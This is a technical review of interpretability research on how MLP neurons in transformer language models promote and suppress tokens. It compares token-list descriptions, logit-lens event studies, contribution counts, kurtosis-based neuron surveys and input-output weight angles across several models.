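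They also tried to activate SAE features that no text in a large dataset had activated, by writing prompts based on the tokens each feature promotes or suppresses. This worked for 62% of features from the residual stream but only 9.1% of those from MLP layers.

Token lists take much less computation to produce than collections of activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate about 140 times less for all the neurons in Gemma 2 2B, even when the search for activating texts covers only a small sample. But the vocabulary reading can't describe everything. A neuron that tracks a token's position in the text, for example, may have no natural description in words.

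Automated descriptions can also look more coherent than the lists behind them. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses a language model to turn a feature's activating, promoted and suppressed tokens into one or two sentences, partly because the token lists often contain unrelated or random terms. The instructions allow the model to ignore incoherent tokens. This may well improve the descriptions, but it removes the evidence a human annotator would use to judge a list meaningless.

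### Later comparisons

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compared three sets of descriptions for 150 neurons from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. The first set combined activating texts with token lists, the second came from Transluce's method, and the third came from splitting each neuron's weights into more readable parts. A judge model received a text that activated the neuron and chose which of two descriptions explained it better.

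On the 100 texts that activated each neuron most strongly, the split-neuron descriptions roughly tied with those that combined texts and token lists. On the texts ranked 100 to 500, they won 63% to 69% of comparisons against Transluce's. Descriptions based on a neuron's strongest responses may therefore miss what it does at ordinary levels of activity. But all of these comparisons concern what makes the neuron fire, and the token lists came from its input weights. The comparisons don't test whether a value vector's token list describes the neuron's effect on the output.

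A description that correctly predicts what activates a neuron may not predict the neuron's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who tested neurons that GPT-4 had described from activating texts and found that the neurons had no causal influence on the concepts in those descriptions. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that several input-based scores were negatively correlated with a score based on intervening in the model. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) complain in *FADE* that the field has no standard way to evaluate descriptions, which makes results from different studies hard to compare.

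The output test comes closest to checking what a value vector does, but under artificial conditions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues hold the neuron at the same value at every position and choose values that shift the model's next-token predictions by a set amount. If a neuron is normally too weak to affect a prediction, they raise its value until it does. A pass shows that the description fits the neuron's effect when the neuron is amplified.

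## Adding up the pushes on one prediction: promotion versus elimination

In their output test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues set neurons to fixed values to see what changed. Other researchers record how much each neuron pushes the logits on ordinary text, without intervening, and ask how one token ends up ahead of tens of thousands of others. Neurons could raise that token's logit, lower the logits of other tokens, or do both.

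### When a token takes or loses first place

In 2022, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens to rank all the tokens before and after each MLP layer in two models, WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2. They used 2,000 examples from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Neither model had seen these examples in training.

They studied two kinds of event. In a saturation event, an MLP layer moves the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stays through the last layer. In an elimination event, an MLP layer drops the leading token from first place to a lower rank. For each example, they used the elimination event in which the leading token fell furthest.

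For each event, they picked the ten neurons in that layer with the longest sub-updates and recorded how strongly each pushed the token that took or lost the lead. A sub-update's length is the size of the coefficient times the length of the value vector. The table shows the largest, mean and smallest of the ten pushes, averaged over all events.

| Model | Event | Largest push | Mean push | Smallest push |
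|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Token takes first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Token loses first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | Token takes first place | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Token loses first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

For comparison, ten random neurons from the same layer gave average largest and smallest pushes of no more than 0.2 in either direction.

The pushes on a token that falls from first place average close to zero, and the strongest upward and downward pushes are about the same size. We would expect a clearly negative average if neurons eliminated leaders by pushing them down. Tokens that take first place receive a much stronger maximum push. Geva and colleagues conclude that MLP layers work mainly by promotion, and that a leader falls because other tokens overtake it.

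The GPT-2 results support this better than the WikiLM results. Multiplying each mean by ten gives the combined push of the ten neurons. In GPT-2, that is about 13 for a token taking first place and about 1 for a token losing it. In WikiLM, the push on a token taking first place is less than 0.1, so on balance the ten neurons hardly raised it. The token must have taken first place because the layer's other 4,086 neurons raised it or because its rivals fell.

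Ten neurons also typically account for only about 5% of the total length of a layer's sub-updates, though the share exceeds 10% in some layers. Thousands of weak downward pushes could add up to a large effect without appearing in the table.

Geva and colleagues also scored only tokens that gained or lost first place, so a neuron that keeps a plausible token from reaching first place would appear in neither kind of event. They inferred that rival tokens rose in the elimination events, but they didn't measure the pushes on those rivals. Even a push of zero can lower a token's relative score. If the ten neurons raise the average token by 1, a token that they leave at zero falls relative to the average.

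The evidence is also limited because both models are small by today's standards and neither has gated neurons, although some of GPT-2's strongest sub-updates did have negative coefficients.

### Strong downward pushes near the output

In earlier layers, the mean push on the current leader is zero or higher, but in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, some of the strongest sub-updates push the leader down hard. The saturation figures in the table exclude the last layer, so they omit some of this suppression.

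To find the neurons responsible, Geva and colleagues sorted each model's value vectors into 10,000 clusters by direction. They then looked for clusters that often pushed the leader up or down by an extreme amount, more than 10 in GPT-2 or 5 in WikiLM. A few clusters, which together held 1.7% of GPT-2's value vectors and 1.1% of WikiLM's, accounted for these pushes. Some, found at all depths, promote common tokens such as "the". Others, found only in the upper layers, promote rare or unlikely tokens, which lowers a common leader relative to most of the vocabulary.

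These vectors are mostly active when the text so far has three tokens or fewer, or when the next token is easy to guess, such as the period at the end of a sentence. Geva and colleagues suggest that the vectors promoting unlikely tokens leave the top tokens unchanged because the top prediction is often already fixed by then. But in a separate count of 10,000 examples, 34% of GPT-2's predictions and 15% of WikiLM's needed the last layer.

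### Counting with and without the sign

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin avoids two of these problems by including every neuron in every layer and measuring each push relative to the average over the vocabulary. Oskin also includes attention, divided into channels (single coordinates of an attention head's output). The main model has 46,080 neurons and channels in total.

Each component makes a positive or negative direct contribution to the predicted token's final logit, and the sum of these is the net contribution. To count how many components account for a prediction, a researcher can add the contributions from largest to smallest until they reach 90% of the total. This count depends on which total the researcher uses.

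Suppose ten components contribute +1 each, another 10,000 contribute +0.01 each, and a further 10,000 contribute −0.01 each. The small contributions cancel, so the net is 10, and nine of the large ones reach 90% of it. But the positive contributions add up to 110 and the absolute values to 210, and reaching 90% of either total takes thousands of components. The table compares this invented case with Oskin's main model.

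| Total | Components needed for 90%, invented case | Components needed for 90%, main model |
|---|---|---|
| Net | 9 | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 8,910 | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 17,910 | 23,971 |

The figures for the main model are medians over 115 predictions to which it gave a probability of at least 0.3. Its downward contributions typically add up to 20 times the net contribution. Across 18 models, 12 of them trained by other organizations, the median is seven times the net contribution.

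The net is a reasonable total for explaining the final logit, since the components outside the 53 supply only 10% of it. However, if the downward contributions are 20 times the net, the upward ones must be 21 times the net. The 53 components then supply 90% of the net but only about 4% of the total upward push, and downward pushes cancel nearly all the rest.

Ranking components by signed contribution finds ones that matter for the particular token. When Oskin removed the top 16, the predicted token's logit fell by 5.1 times the average change in the other logits. Removing the 16 with the largest absolute contributions gave a ratio of 2.9, partly because some of those had been lowering the token's logit.

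The exact count depends on choices that have little to do with the prediction. About a quarter of the 53 components are attention channels, and counting each attention head as one component reduces the total to 24. Retraining the same model from different random starting points gave median counts between 45 and 107.

### Removing components and keeping only a few

A direct contribution doesn't show what would happen without the component, so Oskin also ran two kinds of intervention.

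In the first experiment, Oskin looked for components that are necessary for a prediction. Oskin set the top-ranked components to zero at the position where the model makes the prediction, reran the model, and zeroed more components until the predicted token changed. This took a median of 13 components. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen components changed at most 5% of predictions. Replacing the top-ranked components' output with their average output, or with their output on another text, gave results similar to zeroing.

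The 13 components are necessary as a group, but removing any one of them alone might not change a prediction. The median also excludes the 27% of predictions that did not change even after removal of the whole set of components that carried 90% of the net.

In the second intervention, Oskin looked for a set of components that is enough by itself to produce the prediction. Oskin kept a few components at the position, set all the others there to zero, and ran the other positions normally. The remaining neurons then computed new coefficients from what was left in the residual stream. The search started with the necessary components, added others that supplied their missing inputs, and then removed every component the prediction didn't need.

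The median set had eight components. Eight random components reproduced the prediction in none of 115 cases, and the eight with the largest contributions reproduced it in 7%. Oskin had already excluded the 12% of predictions that the model still made with every component set to zero.

This shows that a small sufficient set exists, but the full model may not depend on it. The search checks for the known answer at every step. When Oskin started it from random components instead, the new set shared no components with the original for a fifth of predictions. Setting everything outside the set to zero also removes the downward pushes, so a token may need much less support than it does in the full model.

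The result can depend heavily on what replaces the other components' outputs. When Oskin kept the high-contribution components without running the search, replacing the other outputs with zeros preserved 33% of predictions, but replacing them with their averages preserved only 5%. But the small sets do not depend entirely on using zeros. Another search found a median of 16 components with zeros and 18 when a fixed linear map replaced the missing outputs.

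In the 12 models from other organizations, which have 124 million to 7 billion parameters, 31 to 330 components carried 90% of the net, 6 to 34 were necessary, and 2 to 16 were sufficient.

### How far a token list narrows the answer

The token lists of neurons that contribute to a prediction are not necessarily good guides to it. In Oskin's main model, the coefficient accounted for 52% of the variation in contributions. The tokens that a component helped predict ranked, on average, at the 86th percentile of its list, with about 7,000 of the vocabulary's 50,257 tokens above them. However, a third of these tokens ranked in the top 1%.

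One of Oskin's examples ends with "a second Brexit referendum is looking more and more", and the model predicts "likely" with a probability of 0.58. A layer 8 neuron that fires on words such as "more" and "very" has "likely" tenth on its token list. A layer 9 neuron has it 14th, among modal verbs such as "might". The prediction also depends on a layer 7 neuron that promotes word endings such as "es" and "ing", but "likely" is below 3,000th place on its list, so the list would give no reason to connect that neuron with this prediction.

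The predicted token usually emerges from the sum of the contributing vectors. Oskin measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the direction that would raise the predicted token. The typical similarity was only 0.07, but the sum of the vectors reached 0.45, about three times the value for the best single vector.

In the gated models Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, 48% and 47% of the components carrying a prediction had negative coefficients, compared with none in GPT-2. A negative coefficient reverses a token list, so when Oskin amplified these components, the tokens at the top moved in the direction predicted by an unsigned reading only 4% to 11% of the time.

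### Overtaken or pushed down

The large opposing contributions don't contradict the 2022 promotion claim, because the two studies measured different things. Geva and colleagues asked which way the strongest neurons in one MLP layer push a token as it gains or loses the lead. Oskin asked how many components, across all layers and including attention, account for the final logit of the predicted token. A token can receive many downward pushes and still end up with the highest logit because of a few strong upward ones. The 2022 results already include pushes in both directions. When a GPT-2 token took first place for good, the most negative of the ten pushes on it averaged −4.9.

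Another of Oskin's experiments tests the promotion claim more directly, using 100 pairs of texts for each of six models. The two texts in a pair end in the same four tokens, but the model confidently predicts a different next token for each. The token predicted for one text is therefore a serious candidate that the model does not predict for the other.

The losing token still had a positive net contribution in at least 95% of pairs. Its strongest promoters gave it roughly half to three quarters of the push they gave it where it won, and it lost by a median of three to five logits. So the winning token overtook it, much as the 2022 study had inferred.

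Oskin then checked whether the loser received more downward push than other tokens. In the main model, the downward contributions were 0.96 times the upward ones for the loser, 0.97 times for another token from the model's top 50, and 1.02 times for a random token. In GPT-2, the ratios were 0.86, 0.88 and 1.01. Removing the eight components that pushed the loser down most raised its logit by 1.6 in GPT-2, but the same operation raised the other top-50 token by 1.8. Oskin concludes that these models have no circuits for "not this".

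That is good evidence against suppression aimed at a particular runner-up, but weaker evidence against suppression of whole groups of tokens, which could lower the runner-up and the comparison token equally. Medians over 100 pairs could also hide neurons that matter only occasionally. Surveys of output weights do find neurons that strongly lower sets of related tokens, and Oskin cites McDougall and colleagues' 2023 study of attention heads that suppress a token the model is about to copy.

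### Housekeeping or interference

If most of the downward push isn't aimed at rival tokens, it needs another explanation. Oskin attributes it to housekeeping, which means carrying information between layers and keeping the residual stream organized. The main evidence is that a linear map of each layer's incoming state, the same for every text, accounts for 74% of what the layer adds. When the map's prediction replaced one layer's output, the model still chose the same token in a median of 92% of cases.

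The 74% is a ratio of lengths. In squared lengths, the more usual measure of variance explained, it is about 55%. Both figures cover everything a layer writes, not just its downward pushes on the predicted token. A fixed map can also include real suppression. For example, it could subtract the current token's own vector at every position, which would lower that token's logit each time.

More direct evidence comes from splitting each component's activation into its average over all positions and the deviation from that average. In the main model, the constant part accounts for about three quarters of both the upward and the downward contributions. Constant pushes can't explain why the model predicts different tokens at different positions. But their share falls to about half in GPT-2 and about a quarter in the Gemma and Qwen models tested, where most of the opposing push therefore varies with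 the text.

Constant pushes can also distort the net count. In one retrained copy of the main model, four attention channels wrote nearly the same large vectors at every position, and one or two components appeared to account for the whole prediction. After Oskin subtracted each component's average, the count was 94.

Another possibility is that many of the pushes are side effects. In superposition, a model represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The features' vectors must then overlap, so writing one feature also moves the logits of unrelated tokens. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such side effects in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

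Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the layer's output from features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They then multiplied the matrices together to get one number, the static score, for the effect of each feature on each token, and similar numbers for the model's other connections.

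For each connection, Turner and colleagues measured how much it changes the model's predictions, which they call its effectiveness. When the connection leads directly to a token, this is approximately

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of [s² · p(1 − p)]

Here w is the static score, s is the activation and p is the token's probability. A large static score has little effect if the token is never plausible when the feature is active. They also measured helpfulness, or how much the model's average loss rises when they remove the connection. They defined interference as irrelevant or harmful connections.

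In one example, the model has to complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That connection can only hurt the predictions, although its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the strongest connections from "IN". The model still predicts "E". The direct path, attention and the MLP each give their highest score to a different wrong token, but all three score "E" fairly high, so it has the highest total.

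Interference also affects the top entries of token lists. One feature responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, but its list begins with Arabic-script tokens, and those connections are ineffective and harmful. The list for a feature that responds to Chinese text is much more informative. Its top entries are the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these connections improve the predictions.

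Removing the least effective 70% of connections in this model raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful. Negative connections, including those that lower a token's logit, made up about 30% of the total effectiveness, so not all downward pushes are side effects.

Interference and opposing contributions are different categories. The "utions" connection is interference that pushes a token up, and a connection that pushes an implausible token down may be useful. The predicted tokens in Oskin's models had probabilities of at least 0.3, so low plausibility can't explain why the downward pushes on them do so little damage. Upward pushes must cancel the downward ones. Turner and colleagues did not measure how much of the downward push on correct tokens is interference, and they note that their measurements don't scale well to frontier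 models.

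## Surveys of output weights: neurons that predict, suppress or divide the vocabulary

Searching the weights can find neurons that suppress whole groups of related tokens, which Oskin's comparison of losing tokens with other candidates could miss. The distribution of a neuron's static scores shows whether it mainly affects a few tokens and whether it promotes or suppresses them.

### Three statistics for a token list

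GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons and 50,257 tokens, which makes about 4.9 billion static scores. To survey them all, researchers reduce each neuron's list to three numbers. If s is a token's score, μ the average score and σ the standard deviation, then

variance = average of (s − μ)²

skew = average of [(s − μ) / σ]³

excess kurtosis = average of [(s − μ) / σ]⁴ − 3

The variance measures how far apart the neuron pushes the tokens. Cubing a number keeps its sign, so the skew is positive when the most extreme scores are high and negative when they are low. Kurtosis uses the fourth power, so a token six standard deviations from the average adds 1,296 times as much to it as a token one standard deviation away. Subtracting 3 gives a bell curve an excess kurtosis of zero. Avrahamy and colleagues explain that a neuron with high kurtosis acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on the rest,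 and that the sign of the skew then shows whether it promotes or suppresses those few.

The table applies the statistics to four invented neurons. The vocabulary has 20 tokens, of which two are years and ten begin with a space.

| Invented neuron | Scores | Variance | Skew | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear role | Ten tokens at 0, four each at +0.3 and −0.3, one each at +0.6 and −0.6 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.1 |
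| Prediction neuron | The two years at +0.9, the other 18 tokens at −0.1 | 0.09 | +2.7 | 5.1 |
| Suppression neuron | The two years at −0.9, the other 18 tokens at +0.1 | 0.09 | −2.7 | 5.1 |
| Partition neuron | Tokens with a leading space at +0.9, tokens without one at −0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | −2.0 |

The prediction and suppression neurons differ only in the sign of their skew. A partition neuron splits the vocabulary into two large groups, raising one and lowering the other. It has no outliers, so its kurtosis is the lowest possible, but its variance is nine times that of the prediction neuron.

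Kurtosis is higher when a neuron promotes a small set of tokens. In a list with only two levels, like the last three in the table, excess kurtosis falls to zero once the promoted set reaches about 21% of the vocabulary. A neuron that promoted every token in a very broad class would therefore not be counted as a prediction neuron.

Kurtosis also doesn't depend on which tokens are the outliers. Two unrelated tokens at +0.9 would give the same figures as the two years. A prediction neuron should promote a coherent set of tokens, so identifying one also requires checking what the extreme tokens have in common.

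### Five copies of GPT-2 medium

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied these statistics to five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting points. They first looked for universal neurons, which fire on the same text in every copy. Across 100 million tokens, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy met their cutoff. Almost all the universal neurons in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons.

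To check for coherence, they wrote several hundred automatic tests, each of which sorts tokens into two groups, such as those with and without a digit. A test's score is the share of the variance that the grouping explains:

share explained = 1 − (average variance within the two groups) / (total variance)

The average weights each group by its size. For the invented partition neuron, a test for leading spaces would explain all the variance. The tests can only detect properties that someone has thought to include.

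One neuron in GPT-2 medium raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, most of which appear in text as years, and leaves most other tokens nearly unchanged. Another lowers the logits of the same numbers, and a third lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. One partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of those that don't. In GPT-2's vocabulary a leading space usually marks the start of a new word, so this neuron pushes the model toward starting a new word rather than continuing the current one.

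Gurnee and colleagues then calculated the statistics for every neuron in all five copies. They used the cosine similarity between the value vector and each token's unembedding vector, which divides out the length of both. This stops tokens with unusually long vectors from filling the extremes of every list. It also removes information about how strongly the neuron affects the logits, since a value vector and a copy ten times as long have identical cosine similarities.

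The five copies show nearly the same pattern by depth. Prediction neurons become increasingly common from about the middle of the network. In the last few layers, the balance shifts abruptly and suppression neurons become much more numerous. GPT-2's tied embeddings could have produced this pattern artificially, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results.

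### Revising the promotion claim

Gurnee and colleagues present this as a refinement of the 2022 claim that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts. In their version, *late* MLP layers both promote and suppress concepts. They suggest that the model first makes positive predictions, which suppression neurons then sharpen or calibrate at the very end.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. In 2022, Geva and colleagues traced some of the strong downward pushes near the output to value vectors that promote rare or unlikely tokens. Only differences between logits matter, so raising nearly the whole vocabulary has the same effect as lowering the few remaining tokens, and both produce the same negative skew. Some vectors described as promoting unlikely tokens in the earlier study may therefore count as suppression neurons in the later one.

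The survey is good evidence that training reliably produces vectors that suppress sets of tokens. It is weaker evidence about how much suppression contributes to a typical prediction, because it counts neurons without adding up their effects.

### Neurons that fire before the tokens they suppress

Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the logits of years is especially active just before a token such as "1970".

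Their explanation is that these neurons fire when a token from the set is plausible but not certain. An invented example shows how this could help the model. Suppose the next token is a year at 1% of positions. A year-suppressing neuron fires at 2% of positions, and a year follows in 30% of those cases. The neuron then fires before 60% of all years but at only 1.4% of other positions, even though a year doesn't follow most of its firings.

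Now suppose that earlier layers have given years a combined probability of 50% whenever the neuron fires, but years follow only 30% of the time. A push of about −0.85 on the years, relative to the other tokens, corrects the probability to 30%. The prediction gets worse when a year does follow, but the average loss on whether a year comes next falls from 0.69 to 0.61.

GPT-2 medium has several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for the same class of tokens. This led Gurnee and colleagues to hypothesize that the neurons work as an ensemble, each computing a noisy estimate of whether a token in that class, such as a year, comes next. If their errors are partly independent, the combined estimate is more reliable and better calibrated than any single one.

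The same behavior might explain some self-repair, a connection Gurnee and colleagues also make. Removing a neuron that promotes years leaves less evidence for a year in the residual stream by the last layers. The suppression neurons then presumably fire less, which restores part of the lost probability.

Gurnee and colleagues list several other reasons a model might have many similar neurons, to explain the near-duplicates they found among universal neurons. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favors spreading a job over several neurons rather than giving it to one. Some neurons may be left over from an earlier stage of training. Others may respond alike to common features but differently to rare ones. Few of the neurons had almost identical weights, which Gurnee and colleagues take as evidence for either ensembling (combining the outputs of several similar neurons) or differences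 on rare features.

Two experiments would test the ensemble hypothesis more directly. One would measure whether the neurons for a class make different mistakes, by correlating their activations separately at positions where a year follows and positions where it doesn't. If they all fail on the same texts, combining them gains little. The other would remove all the year-suppressing neurons together. The model should then give years more probability than their frequency justifies, and its average loss should rise, although it should do better at positions where a year comes next. Removing one of the neurons should have only a small effect.

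Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran a partial test. They collected 24-token passages, half of which were followed by "ing", and took 32 prediction and suppression neurons for "ing" from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) to tell from the neurons' activations whether "ing" came next. Every probe trained on a group of neurons beat every probe trained on a single neuron. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, as we'd expect if these fire when their tokens are likely. Probes on some groups of prediction neurons were more accurate than the model's own top prediction.

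This shows that the neurons together carry more information than any one of them alone, but a probe with more inputs will usually do better whether or not the model is ensembling. The probe also learns the best weights for combining the neurons, while the model has to use its existing value vectors. The comparison with the model is not quite fair either, because a probe chooses between two answers and the model has to rank its whole vocabulary.

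### Stages of inference

Lad and colleagues fit the two types of neuron into a larger account of what transformers do at each depth. They deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped neighboring ones, without any retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy under most of these changes, though losing the first layer was catastrophic. From these and other experiments they propose four stages:

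1. **Detokenization:** attention in the early layers combines tokens that belong to the same word or name.
2. **Feature engineering:** the model works out properties of the text but gets little closer to a particular next token.
3. **Prediction ensembling:** from about the middle, many components contribute to a prediction.
4. **Residual sharpening:** the last layers remove features and candidate tokens that the prediction no longer needs.

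They describe the evidence as tentative and the boundaries as fuzzy, with more than one stage sometimes under way at once.

Part of the evidence for the last two stages is neuron counts in 11 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft Phi families. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network. Their number peaks about 85% of the way through and then falls, and suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers. The logit lens prediction moves quickly toward the model's final prediction as the number of prediction neurons rises, and it continues to do so, sometimes even faster, after the number falls.

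The two measurements are not fully independent, because both use the unembedding matrix. If the later layers simply start writing in the output's coordinates, prediction neurons will appear and the logit lens will improve at the same time. For the same reason, the model may already be making progress on its prediction in the first half of its layers, even though prediction neurons are absent there.

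The name "residual sharpening" also doesn't fit every model. Lad and colleagues measured the entropy of the logit lens prediction, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. In some models, including Pythia, entropy sometimes rises in the final layers, so the prediction becomes flatter. Suppression can flatten a prediction by lowering the most likely token or sharpen it by lowering the alternatives. But the researchers compared entropy and neuron counts by layer without removing the suppression neurons, so other components, such as entropy neurons, could be responsible for the changes in entropy.

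Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, also counted prediction and suppression neurons in looped models, which run the same block of layers several times before each prediction. They found that the shares of each type by depth resemble those in ordinary transformers. They show this only in graphs and treat it as secondary evidence, because a neuron's weights, and therefore its type, are the same in every loop.

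In most of the looped models Blayney and colleagues studied, the prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in separate final layers that run only once. Ouro has no such layers, and its prediction and suppression neurons are inside the repeated block, so they can act on every pass. In Ouro's later loops, the logit lens becomes less accurate through the early layers and then recovers. Blayney and colleagues interpret this as the model converting its state out of a form close to the output vocabulary before working on it again. Both findings about Ouro make sense if these neurons write predictions, but the study didn't switch them off to check.

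### Cutoffs and gated neurons

The number of neurons assigned to these roles depends heavily on the threshold researchers choose. Gurnee and colleagues used a kurtosis cutoff of 10 when they compared the skews of different neurons; a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. Lad and colleagues classified nearly 15% of the neurons per layer in the Phi models as prediction neurons and 25% as suppression neurons, several times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia.

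Gerstner and Schütze found a much smaller share in OLMo-7B, a gated model with 352,256 neurons. They chose in advance to label the 1,000 neurons with the highest variance as partition neurons. They then raised the kurtosis cutoff for prediction and suppression neurons until neither group overlapped with the partition neurons, which took an excess kurtosis of about 231. This left 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons, about 0.5% of the total. Even counting partition neurons and a few other types, more than 99% of the model's neurons had no label.

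The unlabeled neurons may still affect the output. The cutoff is so high that the labels cover only the most extreme lists, and a lower one would have labeled more neurons. Gerstner and Schütze also state that the scheme of Gurnee and colleagues covers 1% to 5% of neurons, but that range is the share of neurons that are universal. The universal neurons and those the scheme covers overlap in the later layers, but they are not the same group.

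In a gated model, skew can't separate prediction from suppression, because a neuron's activation can be negative, which reverses its effect on each token. One neuron in layer 30 of OLMo-7B has "when" at the bottom of its token list. Its activation ranged from −6.14 to 2.67, so its strongest activations promote "when", although skew alone would classify it as a suppression neuron.

Gerstner and Schütze tried to guess the coefficient's usual sign from the weights. If a neuron's gate vector and linear input vector point in similar directions, an input that opens the gate tends to give a positive linear reading too, which makes the coefficient positive. If they point in opposite directions, the coefficient tends to be negative. They therefore multiplied the skew by the cosine similarity of the two vectors and used the sign of the result. They call this "not very trustworthy", and in most of the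 neurons they studied the two vectors are close to perpendicular, so the cosine similarity is weak evidence of the sign. This makes the total of 410 suppression neurons uncertain. Most of the labeled neurons were in the final layers, as in GPT-2, and this finding doesn't depend on the sign.

Neither the token lists nor the statistics show when or how often a neuron fires. Gurnee and colleagues had to run the model on text to find that suppression neurons are most active before the tokens they suppress.

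## Comparing what a neuron detects with what it writes: erasure and weakening

A neuron's input weights and its value vector have the same dimension as the residual stream, so researchers can compare them without projecting them onto the vocabulary. The comparison shows whether the neuron adds more of what it detects, writes something unrelated, or removes part of what made it fire. Removal is common, and it changes how to read the bottom of the neuron's token list.

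### Token detectors that push down their own triggers

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Because OPT uses ReLU, it is easy to record which tokens turn a neuron on. Using more than 5 million tokens of text and code, they looked for token detectors, which fire when the current token is one of a small group and hardly ever otherwise. A neuron had to meet three conditions:

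1. One to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. It fires at least 95% of the time when a given token appears. Only tokens that pass this test count as detected.
3. The detected tokens together account for at least 95% of its activations.

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its 2.4 million neurons. Most respond to variants of a single word. One neuron in layer 10 detects "school", "School", "schools", "schooling" and a few similar tokens. The tokens it promotes most include "girl", "boy", "House" and "district", which plausibly follow "school", and the tokens it suppresses most are spellings of "school" itself. A neuron in layer 5 that detects "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather", though it suppresses two unrelated word fragments, "bart" and "antry", even more.

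More than 80% of the token detectors have value vectors that point away from their triggers. This figure counts only direction, so we would expect about half by chance, and the triggers are not always the tokens that the neurons suppress most.

The annotators in the 2022 study by Geva and colleagues read only the top 30 tokens of each list. For the "school" neuron, they would have seen the promoted words that follow "school" (highest score 0.10) and missed the stronger suppression at the bottom of the list (lowest score −0.15). These neurons subtract the current token from the residual stream. Voita and colleagues argue that looking at the top of the list had encouraged researchers to assume that later updates gradually bury the token instead.

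The lists can't show whether the subtraction removes information about the current word or stops the model from predicting "school school". OPT has tied embeddings, so a vector that lowers the logit of "school" also points away from the vector that represented "school" at the input. The suppression neurons found in surveys of output weights are a different category, because they are defined without regard to what makes them fire.

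### The angle between input and output weights

Token detectors are a small minority, but any neuron's input weights k can be compared with its value vector v using the cosine similarity:

cos(k, v) = (k · v) / (length of k × length of v)

Suppose both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is −0.6. If the residual stream's component along k is 5 and the neuron uses ReLU with no bias, the coefficient is also 5. The sub-update changes the component along k by 5 × (−0.6) = −3, which leaves 2, so the neuron has removed 60% of what it detected. The rest of the value vector is perpendicular to k and can carry new information, such as words that follow "school".

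Two random vectors with 1,024 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 medium, typically have a cosine of about ±0.03. The cosine between a trained neuron's input weights and its value vector is often much larger in magnitude. *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models* (Kearney, 2023) reported both "erasure" and "preserve" neurons in GPT-2 and GPT-J. In these models, value vectors matched the input weights of their own layer much more closely than those of the next layer.

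Gurnee and colleagues found that in GPT-2 and a small Pythia model, almost all the neurons that fire very frequently have input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions. They could not explain this pattern. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network. Few cosines between input and output weights are above about 0.8 or below about −0.8.

These neurons are nearly always on, so they behave roughly like linear functions. Each one shrinks its direction by a similar fraction on almost any text rather than removing particular words, so they can't work the way token detectors do, which fire on only a few tokens.

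### Six classes of gated neurons

Gerstner and Schütze compare a gated neuron's value vector v with its gate vector g and its linear input vector w. The sign matters only for the cosine between w and v, because flipping w and v together leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged but reverses the sign of the cosine between g and v. They treat a cosine as clearly nonzero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5, which gives six classes.

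They call the main types enrichment and depletion. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) instead use "strengthening" and "weakening" in *Closed Gates Leak*, and credit the terms to a 2026 paper by Gerstner and colleagues.

| Class | w compared with v | g compared with v | Effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | Similar | Similar or opposite | Adds to the direction it detects |
| Conditional strengthening | Similar | Unrelated | Adds to the direction of w if the gate's condition holds |
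| Weakening | Opposite | Similar or opposite | Removes part of the direction it detects |
| Conditional weakening | Opposite | Unrelated | Removes part of the direction of w if the gate's condition holds |
| Proportional change | Unrelated | Similar or opposite | Adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the linear reading |
| Orthogonal output | Unrelated | Unrelated | Writes a direction it does not detect |

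Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, the median cosine between w and v is positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama 3.2 3B, 75% of neurons have orthogonal output, and more than four fifths of the rest are conditional strengthening neurons. The other four classes, which include both kinds of weakening neuron, together make up less than 5%.

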